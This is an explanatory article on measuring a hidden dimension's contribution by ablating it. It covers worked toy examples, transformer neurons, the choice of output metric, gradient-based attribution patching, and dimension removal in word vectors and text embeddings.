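# Removing one hidden dimension at a time to measure its contribution, compared with zeroing weights and perturbing inputs

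## The parts of a network that can be removed

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small arithmetic steps, with adjustable numbers that training sets from data. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and computes another list, such as a score for each label the image might have. It also computes many intermediate numbers along the way. Single-dimension ablation measures what one of those intermediate numbers contributes. An experimenter runs the network unchanged, runs it again on the same input with that number replaced (often by zero) or deleted, and compares the two outputs.

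The method is a form of attribution, which means dividing responsibility for an output among parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods by what they score: input features, training examples, or components inside the model. Removing something and measuring the change is a standard technique in all three families. Researchers may cover a patch of an image with a grey square, drop a training example and retrain the network, or switch off an internal component. Ablating a hidden dimension belongs to the last family and changes neither the image nor the training data.

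### A network with three hidden units

A network small enough to work out by hand already has most of the parts. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes three hidden units and an output $y$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 1)$$

$$y = 2h_1 - h_2 + h_3$$

A weight is a number that multiplies one value when the network computes another from it. The weights from the hidden units into $y$ are 2, −1 and 1. The weights from the inputs into $h_2$ are both 1, and the weight from $x_2$ into $h_1$ is 0, so $x_2$ does not appear in the formula for $h_1$. A bias is a number that the network adds regardless of the input. This network has one, the 1 in the formula for $h_3$. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Without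 a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, successive weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum.

A layer is a set of values that the network computes at the same step. The three $h$ values form a hidden layer, called "hidden" because they are neither input nor output. Each value is one coordinate of the layer's vector and is called a hidden dimension, or unit.

Let $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. A forward pass, which runs the computation once from input to output, gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 3$ and $h_3 = 2$, and then $y = 4 - 3 + 2 = 3$. The hidden units' values on this input, 2, 3 and 2, are their activations. With $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the activations become 0, 1 and 2, and the output is 1. Training fixed the weights and the bias, so they stay the same for every input, while the activations depend on the input.

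Replacing an activation with its average instead of zero requires knowing that average. Suppose that the inputs are never negative anywhere in the dataset and that each averages 1. Then ReLU changes nothing, and the average of each sum is the sum of the averages, so $h_1$ averages 1, $h_2$ averages 2, and $h_3$ averages 2.

### Setting one activation to zero

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a network as a causal model, a set of variables each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. A hard intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant. To zero $h_2$ in the small network, an experimenter replaces the rule "add the two inputs and apply ReLU" with the constant 0. The inputs keep their values, as do $h_1$ and $h_3$, because none of them depends on $h_2$. Only $y$, which does depend on $h_2$, has to be recomputed.

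Removing a hidden dimension doesn't change any weights. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) emphasize this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, an early systematic study of the method. They clamp a unit's activity to a fixed value, intervening on activations rather than weights. Zeroing a weight is a different operation with different results, and so is zeroing an input, since $x_1$ feeds two hidden units at once.

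The ablation effect is the output with the unit intact minus the output with the unit ablated. For the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, where the intact output is 3:

| Unit set to zero | Its activation | Its weight into $y$ | Output after removal | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| $h_2$ | 3 | −1 | 6 | −3 |
| $h_3$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The size of an activation does not reliably predict its effect. The largest activation, $h_2$, does not have the largest effect, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ have equal activations but effects that differ by a factor of two. The minus sign on $h_2$ means the unit was lowering the output, so removing it raises the output.

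The three effects add up to 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, which is exactly $y$. Here, then, ablation really does divide the output among the units with nothing left over. The reason lies in the last step. Write $a_i$ for the weight from unit $i$ into the output, so that

$$y = a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + a_3h_3.$$

Zeroing $h_i$ removes only the term $a_ih_i$, so its effect equals that term, and the three effects add up to the output. Effects also add within a group. Zeroing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together lowers the output from 3 to 2, an effect of 1, which is the sum of their separate effects, 4 − 3.

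The effects sum to the output only in special cases like this one, and the equality is easy to break. Adding a bias of 5 to the last step raises the output to 8, but the three effects don't change and still sum to 3. This gap is harmless because the missing 5 belongs to no unit. Nonlinear operations after the hidden layer are a bigger problem, and real networks usually have many of them.

### The same parts in a language model

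Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It then carries one vector per token through the layers. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it.

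An MLP layer is the small network again, with more units and with a vector for an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, give its standard form as

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h$ is the residual-stream vector at one position, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases, and $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function that acts on each coordinate separately. The coordinates that come out of $\sigma$ are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word "neuron" for a value of this kind and use "unit" or "dimension" for a coordinate of any other vector, the residual stream included.

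An experimenter can zero either a neuron or a coordinate of the residual stream, but the neurons are distinct parts of the computation because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately. No such step acts on the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, together with every weight matrix that touches it, would give entirely different coordinates without changing the model's behavior.

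According to the same paper, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Ferrando and colleagues also rewrite the MLP layer in a way that shows what zeroing a neuron does. Leaving out biases, as recent models such as Llama do, the layer's output is

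$$\sum_u n_u\, w_u,$$

where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is the vector of its outgoing weights. Setting $n_u$ to zero deletes one term. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) tests neurons in this way: it sets the chosen activations to zero, leaves all the others unchanged, and so removes the corresponding rows of outgoing weights from the layer's result. Up to this point the arithmetic of the three-unit network carries over in full. The layer's output is a plain sum, and each neuron owns one term of it.

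Ablating a neuron alters the residual stream that every later layer takes as input, so those layers may compute something different. The ablation effect of an early neuron therefore includes these downstream changes.

Normalization layers rescale a vector to control its size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Researchers often treat the divisor as a constant, which makes the operation linear and easy to analyze, but an ablation changes the divisor.

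Suppose the small network divided its three hidden values by their root mean square before the last step. For activations 2, 3 and 2, the divisor is about 2.38, and the output drops from 3 to about 1.26. Zeroing $h_1$ shrinks the divisor to about 2.08, which enlarges the contributions of $h_2$ and $h_3$ even though their own values are unchanged. The three ablation effects are 1.74, −2.41 and 0.78, which sum to 0.11, far from the output of 1.26. In a large model, this distortion should be far smaller, because removing a typical coordinate barely changes a divisor computed from thousands of them. It can still be substantial for a coordinate with an unusually large value.

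The final steps add further nonlinearity. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes the usual sequence. The last state of the residual stream goes through a final LayerNorm, and a matrix of weights then converts it into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The loss is a number that measures how badly the prediction missed. For language models it is typically the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69.

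The same change in a logit can change a probability by different amounts, depending on the starting value. In a choice between two tokens, adding 1 to the logit of one of them can raise its probability from 50% to 73%, or from 99.3% to 99.8%. So two neurons that each add the same amount to a logit can have quite different measured effects on the probability, depending on which one the experimenter removes first. When the experimenter measures a loss, the sign convention is reversed and the ablation effect is the rise in loss, so a positive number still means the unit was helping.

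Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, shows that the effects of removing neurons one at a time can fail badly to add up to the effect of removing them together. Mishra removed groups of 100 neurons from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 8,960 neurons in each MLP layer and 250,880 in all, and measured the loss on the model's written-out reasoning. Across 50 groups, the effect of removing the whole group was positive in 90% of cases, but the sum of the individual effects was negative in every case.

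Mishra attributes the mismatch to cancellation among neurons. Rounding may also contribute, because the typical single-neuron effect was about a quarter of the smallest change the measurement could resolve, and adding up a hundred such effects also adds up their errors. Whatever the cause, the single-neuron scores gave the wrong sign for the group's effect nine times out of ten.

Deciding how much of the output to credit to a hidden dimension is a separate problem from working out what that dimension represents. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the color red in an image. The simplest arrangement would give every feature its own hidden dimension, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. In a distributed representation, each feature is a pattern of activity over many dimensions,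 and each dimension helps represent many features.

Hinton and colleagues built a small network of the second kind, with 20 hidden units between the spellings of 20 words and their meanings. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one hidden unit usually made errors slightly more common on several words rather than wiping out a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times. Modern language models may be closer to this than to the local scheme. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models seem rarely to match a clean feature. If no coordinate carries a feature alone, it is unclear what removing one measures.

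## Scoring a dimension by removing it

The effects in the three-unit network came from a single input. To score the hidden dimensions of a trained model, an experimenter repeats the comparison over a dataset:

1. Choose a layer, a dataset, a measure of the output, a replacement value for each dimension, and the token positions at which to make the replacement.
2. Run the intact network on every input and record the measure.
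3. Pick a dimension $i$ and run every input again. When the computation reaches the chosen layer, write the replacement value $r_i$ over the activation $h_i$ at the chosen positions, and let the later layers compute from the altered vector.
4. For each input, subtract the new measure from the intact one (the other way round for a loss).
5. Average the differences over the dataset.
6. Restore dimension $i$ and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next dimension.

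For $N$ inputs $x$ and a measure $m$, the score of dimension $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[\,m(x) - m(x;\ h_i \leftarrow r_i)\,\big].$$

A neuron in a language model has a separate activation at every token, so its score can depend on which positions are zeroed. Zeroing it only at the last token leaves its earlier activations in place, and later attention layers can still carry their effects to the last token. Zeroing it at every token removes those effects too, so the two scores can differ a lot.

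For $N$ texts and $k$ dimensions, the procedure takes $N$ intact runs and $Nk$ ablated ones. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives this amount of computation as a drawback of exact interventions. For the 250,880 neurons of the reasoning model that Mishra studied, 1,000 texts would mean about 251 million runs. Scoring every position separately would take far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

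### What to measure at the output

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top-ranked answer is right. The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole probability distribution before removal, $P$, with the one after it, $Q$:

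$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

These measures can rank the same units differently. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Suppose that the only possible next tokens are "Mary", "John" and "them", and that the intact model gives them logits of 3, 1 and 0. Mary then has a probability of 84%. Three imaginary units have these effects:

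| Unit removed | New logits (Mary, John, them) | Drop in accuracy | Rise in loss | Drop in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 3, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.06 |
| C | 3, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.07 |

Unit A raises both names relative to "them". It ranks first by loss and KL divergence but has no effect on the logit difference. Unit B lowers the logit of "John", so it ranks first by logit difference. Removing unit C swaps the probabilities of "John" and "them" but leaves that of "Mary" unchanged, so the loss stays the same. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the units, because "Mary" remains the top prediction whichever one is removed.

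None of these rankings is wrong. Unit A is irrelevant if the question is how the model picks one name over the other, so Heimersheim and Nanda mostly prefer the logit difference. The logit difference is also close to linear in what each component adds to the residual stream. They warn, however, that it can shift when a change simply breaks the model. They think accuracy is better suited to a final check than to a search, since it changes only if a contribution pushes an answer over a threshold.

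Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric matters in a real model. They tested the attention heads of GPT-2 small, which are the parallel parts of each attention layer, on 500 sentences like the one about John and Mary. They changed the name in each sentence, ran the model, and restored one head's original output at a time. Earlier research had identified two heads that make the right answer less likely. Both could be detected with logit difference and KL divergence, but only one with probability. Changing the name had already lowered the probability of the right answer, which left little room for it to fall further.

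Averaging in step 5 can hide as much as a bad measure. If zeroing a unit raises the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its score is zero, the same as for a unit connected to nothing. Write $I(x)$ for the effect on input $x$. Kramár and colleagues define a cancellation ratio,

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I(x)\right|}{\sum_x |I(x)|},$$

which is 0 when every effect has the same sign and 1 when they cancel exactly. They found frequent cancellation on sentences of the John-and-Mary type and therefore averaged absolute values. That keeps the unit visible, but the score no longer tells whether the unit helps or harms, and random measurement noise stops averaging out. KL divergence has the same two properties, since it is never negative. Reporting the plain mean next to the mean absolute value costs no extra runs.

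Effects can also cancel within one input. An image network applies the same unit, called a channel, at every location in the picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) separated the positive and negative contributions of each channel in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The two were strongly correlated in early layers, where a channel with large positive contributions to the answer at some locations tended to have large negative ones at others. Most of these contributions cancel when they are added into a single net score for the channel. The correlation faded in later layers.

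### Erasing dimensions of word vectors

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) were early to apply this procedure to language, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. Their networks took word vectors as input. These are lists of numbers that represent words, learned beforehand in a separate training run on large amounts of text. The researchers used 50-dimensional vectors from two standard methods, word2vec and GloVe. For each of eight tasks, they trained a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Three tasks label words in running text, and for these the network also received the neighboring words. The other five predict a property of a single word, such as its suffix or frequency.

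They then set one dimension to zero, kept the trained network fixed, and computed an importance score from the relative change in the cross-entropy loss. Write $L_e$ for the intact network's loss on example $e$, $L_e^{(d)}$ for the loss with dimension $d$ at zero, and $n$ for the number of examples. Their formula then amounts to

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\left(1 - \frac{L_e^{(d)}}{L_e}\right).$$

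The printed formula has the wrong sign for the published results. Each of its terms is negative when removal raises the loss, but the tables, which apply the formula to deleted words, give harmful deletions positive scores. Deleting "masterpiece" from film reviews has a score of 104, and the negative scores, none below −0.93, belong to words whose deletion improved the prediction. The numbers fit $L_e^{(d)}/L_e - 1$. Li and colleagues call the loss a log-likelihood in the text, but dropping the loss's minus sign wouldn't correct the sign of the scores, because it cancels in the ratio. From here on, a positive score means that removal raised the loss.

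This score can't fall below −1, because a loss can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. This can distort an average over examples. Suppose removing the dimension lowers the probability of the right label from 99% to 90% on one example. The loss rises from about 0.01 to 0.105, and the score is 9.5. On another example, the probability drops from 50% to 25%, so the loss doubles and the score is 1. The loss rose about seven times as much on the second example, yet that example adds much less to the average. A single score of 9.5 would even outweigh nine examples on which removal reduced the loss to zero. Averaging the plain difference in loss avoids this problem.

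With word2vec, the importance of a dimension varied by task, with some overlap. Dimension 34, for example, mattered both for parts of speech and for chunking, the task of marking phrase boundaries. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. Li and colleagues deleted it and retrained the networks, and dimension 26 became dominant instead. Only after they had deleted both did the scores spread over most of the other dimensions. Test results for the retrained networks hardly moved:

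| Task | All 50 dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (accuracy) | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
| Named entities (accuracy) | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| Chunking (accuracy) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| Prefix (accuracy) | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.339 |
| Suffix (accuracy) | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.209 |
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Word shape (accuracy) | 0.256 | 0.259 | 0.250 |
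| Word frequency (squared error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 |

The dip on sentiment is probably noise, since it disappears when dimension 26 is also removed and the test set has only 446 words. Word frequency is the exception, with its error rising by 18%. This fits the finding that the size of dimension 31 accounts for 55% of the variation in frequency across words, and dimension 26 for 27%. The taggers seem to have used frequency information because it was available, and they performed about as well without these two sources of it. So the high score of dimension 31 correctly described the network as trained, but it would have been a poor guide to what the task needs, which only the retraining could test.

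Dropout, a training method that zeroes random values so that a network can't rely on any one of them, also made the scores more even. Dimensions 26 and 31 still stood out for predicting frequency.

Hidden units generally had lower and more even scores in higher layers. Li and colleagues infer that the network draws on a few important input dimensions and then spreads the information over many units, so that removing any one unit does little damage. A higher layer is still important even if each of its units scores low, because removing all 50 at once would cut the output off from the input.

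The word scores come from three networks that read film-review sentences one word at a time and grade their sentiment: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, which has gates controlling what it retains, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. "Masterpiece" scored 3.3 in the plain network, 32 in the LSTM and 104 in the bidirectional LSTM. Li and colleagues interpret such gaps as a sign that LSTMs focus better on words that carry sentiment. They may be right, but differences in the networks' confidence could explain part of the gap. The bidirectional LSTM was also the most accurate, at 52.6% against 45.3% for the plain network, and a network that starts with a lower loss gets a higher score for the same increase in loss.

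Negative scores helped find mistakes. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Deleting the one word of praise removed 90% of the loss.

Single deletions can't identify phrases that matter only in combination. To find these, Li and colleagues trained a second network to delete as few words as possible from a hotel review while still changing a classifier's rating of one aspect, such as the rooms or the location. The network mostly deleted phrases about that aspect. When the classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, changing the rating took more deletions, and the network sometimes removed passages about something else. That classifier got only 30% of the room ratings right, so some of the stray deletions may be due to its errors.

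### Large activations with little effect

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used KL divergence to score single dimensions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four transformer language models with 768 dimensions per layer. They set one dimension to zero, compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, and averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. They chose KL divergence over accuracy because they wanted to know how much the predictions changed, whether or not they got worse.

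To zero a dimension, they set its scale and shift in the normalization layer to zero. The layer applies both after dividing by the standard deviation, so zeroing them doesn't change the divisor at that step, which would cause distortion.

They compared the results using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are. It multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths, so each dimension contributes a definite share of the total. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, one dimension had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

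Ranking dimensions by activation would put that dimension first by a huge margin. Yet removing the dimensions that dominated similarity in the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2 barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel add that these "rogue" dimensions often had a larger effect than ordinary ones, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the similarity. The three-unit network showed the same kind of mismatch on a small scale.

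### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Exact ablation needs a separate run for every dimension. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation moves slightly. Hold everything else fixed and write the output as a function $f$ of one activation $h$. Replacing $h$ with $r$ has the effect $f(h) - f(r)$. If $f$ were a straight line with slope $f'(h)$, this would equal

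$$(h - r)\,f'(h).$$

When the replacement value is zero, the estimate is the activation times its gradient. The output of the three-unit network is linear in each hidden unit, so the estimate for $h_1$, $2 \times 2 = 4$, equals the measured effect.

Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, saves computation by working backward from the output to compute the gradients for all hidden dimensions in one pass. When the replacement values come from another input, the method is called attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues report that it takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many neurons the model has.

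The estimate can be wrong when the function is nonlinear. With $f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, $h = 3$ and a replacement of 0, the output falls from 2 to 0, so the true effect is 2. The slope at $h = 3$ is 1, so the estimate is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The estimate is too large because it extends this slope all the way to 0, but the output stops falling once $h$ drops below 1.

The reverse error is more troublesome. Replacing $h = 0.5$ with 3 raises the output from 0 to 2, a true effect of −2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0.5 is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives this as the reason the method is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero. KL divergence is an extreme case because it has its minimum, zero, at the intact activations. Its gradient there is therefore zero for every dimension, and the estimate would rate them all as irrelevant.

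Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the slope along the whole path from $r$ to $h$:

$$(h - r)\int_0^1 f'\big(r + t(h - r)\big)\,dt.$$

In the first ReLU example, the slope is 1 along two-thirds of the path and 0 along the rest, so the result is $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$, which is correct. The method requires computing the gradient at many points, and an exact answer requires a separate path for each unit. Moving all the units at once takes less computation, but each slope then also reflects changes in the other units. Conductance is a related method that moves the network's input along the path instead of the hidden unit.

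Kramár and colleagues tested the single-gradient estimate on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important neurons with less computation than the alternatives they tried, including estimates from ablating random groups. Its worst misses came from flat regions like the one above, especially in attention, and from cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can be larger than their sum. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter and then measuring the top candidates exactly. This corrects estimates that were too high, but it doesn't recover important units whose estimates were too low to be selected.

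Newer tests show that the error varies widely. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with exact effects on 14 model-task combinations, mostly for attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. In one case, the estimate for GPT-2's seventh most important head was too small by a factor of 4.4, so the head was ranked 27th.

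They trace most of the error to curvature in the layers after the component. Correcting for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function made the estimates much worse, with errors above 750%. Correcting for the curvature of the whole downstream network worked better. It cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 53% to 51% on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, and it doubled the error on one task in Pythia-410M, where the step was too large for the approximation. It also wouldn't fix the ReLU example, because the curve is straight at $h = 3$ and bends elsewhere.

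*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 Small with a version that had no LayerNorm and found that the estimates were no more accurate without it. Other nonlinearities therefore probably cause the error, even though an ablation does change the divisor in normalization layers.

The estimate fails altogether in some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, and found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects ($r = 0.089$). For one kind of change to the instruction, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative.

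The estimates are more accurate for single neurons. Zhang and Wang found that their correction improved estimates by only 2–7% when they took a neuron's value after its activation function, which they attribute to the output being nearly linear in that value. A small gain from the correction does not prove that the error was small. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence from patching individual MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B and two Qwen3 models. On a subject–verb agreement task in Gemma, just 32 exact measurements per layer, out of as many as 14,336 neurons, reduced the total error to 1% of the total effect, while factual recall needed 5,664.

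They also found that the errors on a given prompt tend to share a sign, so they can be partly corrected. They measure a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median error, and shift every unmeasured estimate by that amount. They use the remaining computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error in Gemma was 17–26% lower than when they used the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to include neurons with small estimates as well as large ones. When they took the median error from the largest estimates alone and applied it to the rest, the result was worse than no correction in eight of nine settings.

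## Removing one dimension at a time from text embeddings

A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector, its embedding. A search engine can encode a query and every document in its collection, then list the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Exact ablation takes little compute here because there are no later layers to run. An experimenter encodes each text once, drops a coordinate from the stored vectors and scores them again, without needing gradient estimates.

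In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed one dimension at a time from the embeddings of six encoders. The smallest, Paraphrase-MiniLM, produces 384 dimensions. MPNet, Contriever and Sentence-T5 produce 768 each, E5-large produces 1,024, and E5-Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, produces 4,096.

### Removing half the dimensions

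They first removed many dimensions at once, either the last K% or a random K%, with ten random draws for each value of K. They tested the shortened vectors on 14 retrieval datasets and 12 classification datasets. The retrieval score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear in the first ten results, especially near the top.

The encoders kept 95–98% of their classification score and 87–100% of their retrieval score after losing a random half of their dimensions. The paper claims they kept more than 90% throughout, but its table shows that Contriever kept 87.3% on retrieval. E5-Mistral kept about 90% of its performance after losing the last 90% of its dimensions.

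Takeshita and colleagues tested and rejected three explanations from earlier research. One was that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and leave most of the space unused. They trained BERT and T5 as encoders and saved versions during training. Training spread the vectors out and raised the scores, but vectors with half their dimensions removed kept about the same share of the full score throughout. The same experiment tested whether the dimensions were so strongly correlated that the remaining ones could make up for those removed. Training reduced the average correlation, but the share kept again changed little. In T5, spread and correlation were moderately related to the share kept, in the direction the explanations predict (coefficients of 0.36 to 0.47 in size), but in BERT all of these relations ran in the opposite direction.

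The average correlation between pairs of coordinates is a poor measure of redundancy, which weakens the case against it. If 768 coordinates were random mixtures of only 80 underlying numbers, any 80 coordinates would generally be enough to work out the other 688. Yet the typical correlation between two coordinates would be only about 0.09, close to the level in T5.

The last candidate was a small group of dimensions with extreme values, or outliers, like those other researchers had found in BERT's weights. Five encoders had between one and five outliers, and removing them had about the same effect as removing the same number of other dimensions. E5-Mistral had 32 outliers. Its retrieval score was 0.651 without them, compared with an average of 0.626 when the researchers removed 32 other dimensions.

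### Removing each dimension in turn

Takeshita and colleagues then removed every dimension singly and measured the average score on 13 retrieval datasets, from a smaller version of the same collection, and on the 12 classification datasets. They call a dimension "degrading" if the score rises without it. Every encoder had many:

| Encoder | Dimensions | Degrading on retrieval | Degrading on classification |
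|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 117 (30%) | 182 (47%) |
| MPNet | 768 | 595 (77%) | 246 (32%) |
| Contriever | 768 | 498 (65%) | 398 (52%) |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 204 (27%) | 277 (36%) |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 308 (30%) | 430 (42%) |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 2,652 (65%) | 1,932 (47%) |

The dimensions that hurt performance were spread across the whole vector. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that this is why removing many dimensions at random causes only a small net loss, since it removes harmful dimensions along with helpful ones.

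There is a simpler reading, in which no dimension has to be harmful in general. Yang (2026), in *AdaWidth*, a method for searching with shortened vectors, writes the similarity of a query $q$ and a document $d$ as a sum with one term per coordinate, $q_jd_j$, which can be positive or negative. The lead of a relevant document $d^+$ over an irrelevant one $d^-$ is then also a sum:

$$\sum_j q_j\,(d^+_j - d^-_j).$$

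Removing coordinate $j$ deletes one term from the lead, which helps this pair whenever the term is negative. Suppose that the 768 terms follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the lead is $3\sigma\sqrt{768}$, three times the typical size of a sum of 768 independent terms that average zero. The relevant document is well ahead, yet 46% of the terms are negative. A random half of the coordinates would still rank the pair correctly about 99.9% of the time. So a ranking that adds up many small terms can have many degrading dimensions and still be accurate after a large share of its dimensions are removed.

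As with the residual stream, the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. Yang notes that rotating all the query and document vectors together leaves every total unchanged. A rotation can therefore change the number of degrading dimensions without changing the encoder's search results.

### Deleting a coordinate or setting it to zero

Takeshita and colleagues deleted coordinates instead of zeroing them. They mention that zeroing is the usual way to study a model's weights, but they were studying embeddings. They also argue that values vary widely across dimensions, so "zeroing values may have varying impacts on final performance".

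This reason doesn't hold for the similarity scores they used. The dot product of $q$ and $d$ is $\sum_i q_id_i$. If coordinate $j$ is zero in both vectors, its term is zero, so the sum is the same as if the coordinate were missing. A zero also adds nothing to the two lengths in cosine similarity. For example, $q = (1, 2, 2)$ and $d = (2, 1, 2)$ have a cosine similarity of 8/9. Deleting the third coordinate leaves $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, while zeroing it gives $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 0)$. Both pairs have a similarity of 4/5. The coordinate's original value affects how much the score changes, but the change is the same under both operations.

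A classifier trained on the vectors makes no difference. A column of zeros can't affect its predictions, whatever weight the classifier gives it.

Deleting an entry and zeroing it give different results when a later step depends on the number of entries, as LayerNorm does. Deleting the last entry of $(2, 4, 6)$ leaves $(2, 4)$, which LayerNorm turns into $(-1, 1)$ before its learned scale and shift. Zeroing the entry gives $(2, 4, 0)$, which becomes about $(0, 1.22, -1.22)$. The difference is milder with RMSNorm, where the surviving entries differ only by a common factor, about 1.0005 for 1,024 dimensions.

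Replacing a coordinate with its mean is also different from deleting it. If coordinate $j$ is set to the same value $m$ in the query and every document, each dot product is $m^2$ higher than after deletion, so the ranking is the same. Under cosine similarity the ranking can differ, because the replacement also adds $m^2$ to each document's squared length, which lengthens short vectors proportionally more than long ones.

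### Fixed and refitted readouts

The retrieval and classification columns in the table measure different effects of removing a dimension. Both use the standard procedures of *MTEB*, a benchmark for text embeddings introduced by Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022). For retrieval, a program compares the vectors directly by cosine similarity, a fixed readout that doesn't adapt when a dimension is removed. For classification, the program trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds the coordinates, on embeddings of labeled texts and scores it on other texts. After a removal, the program trains a new classifier on the remaining dimensions, so the readout is refitted but the encoder stays the same.

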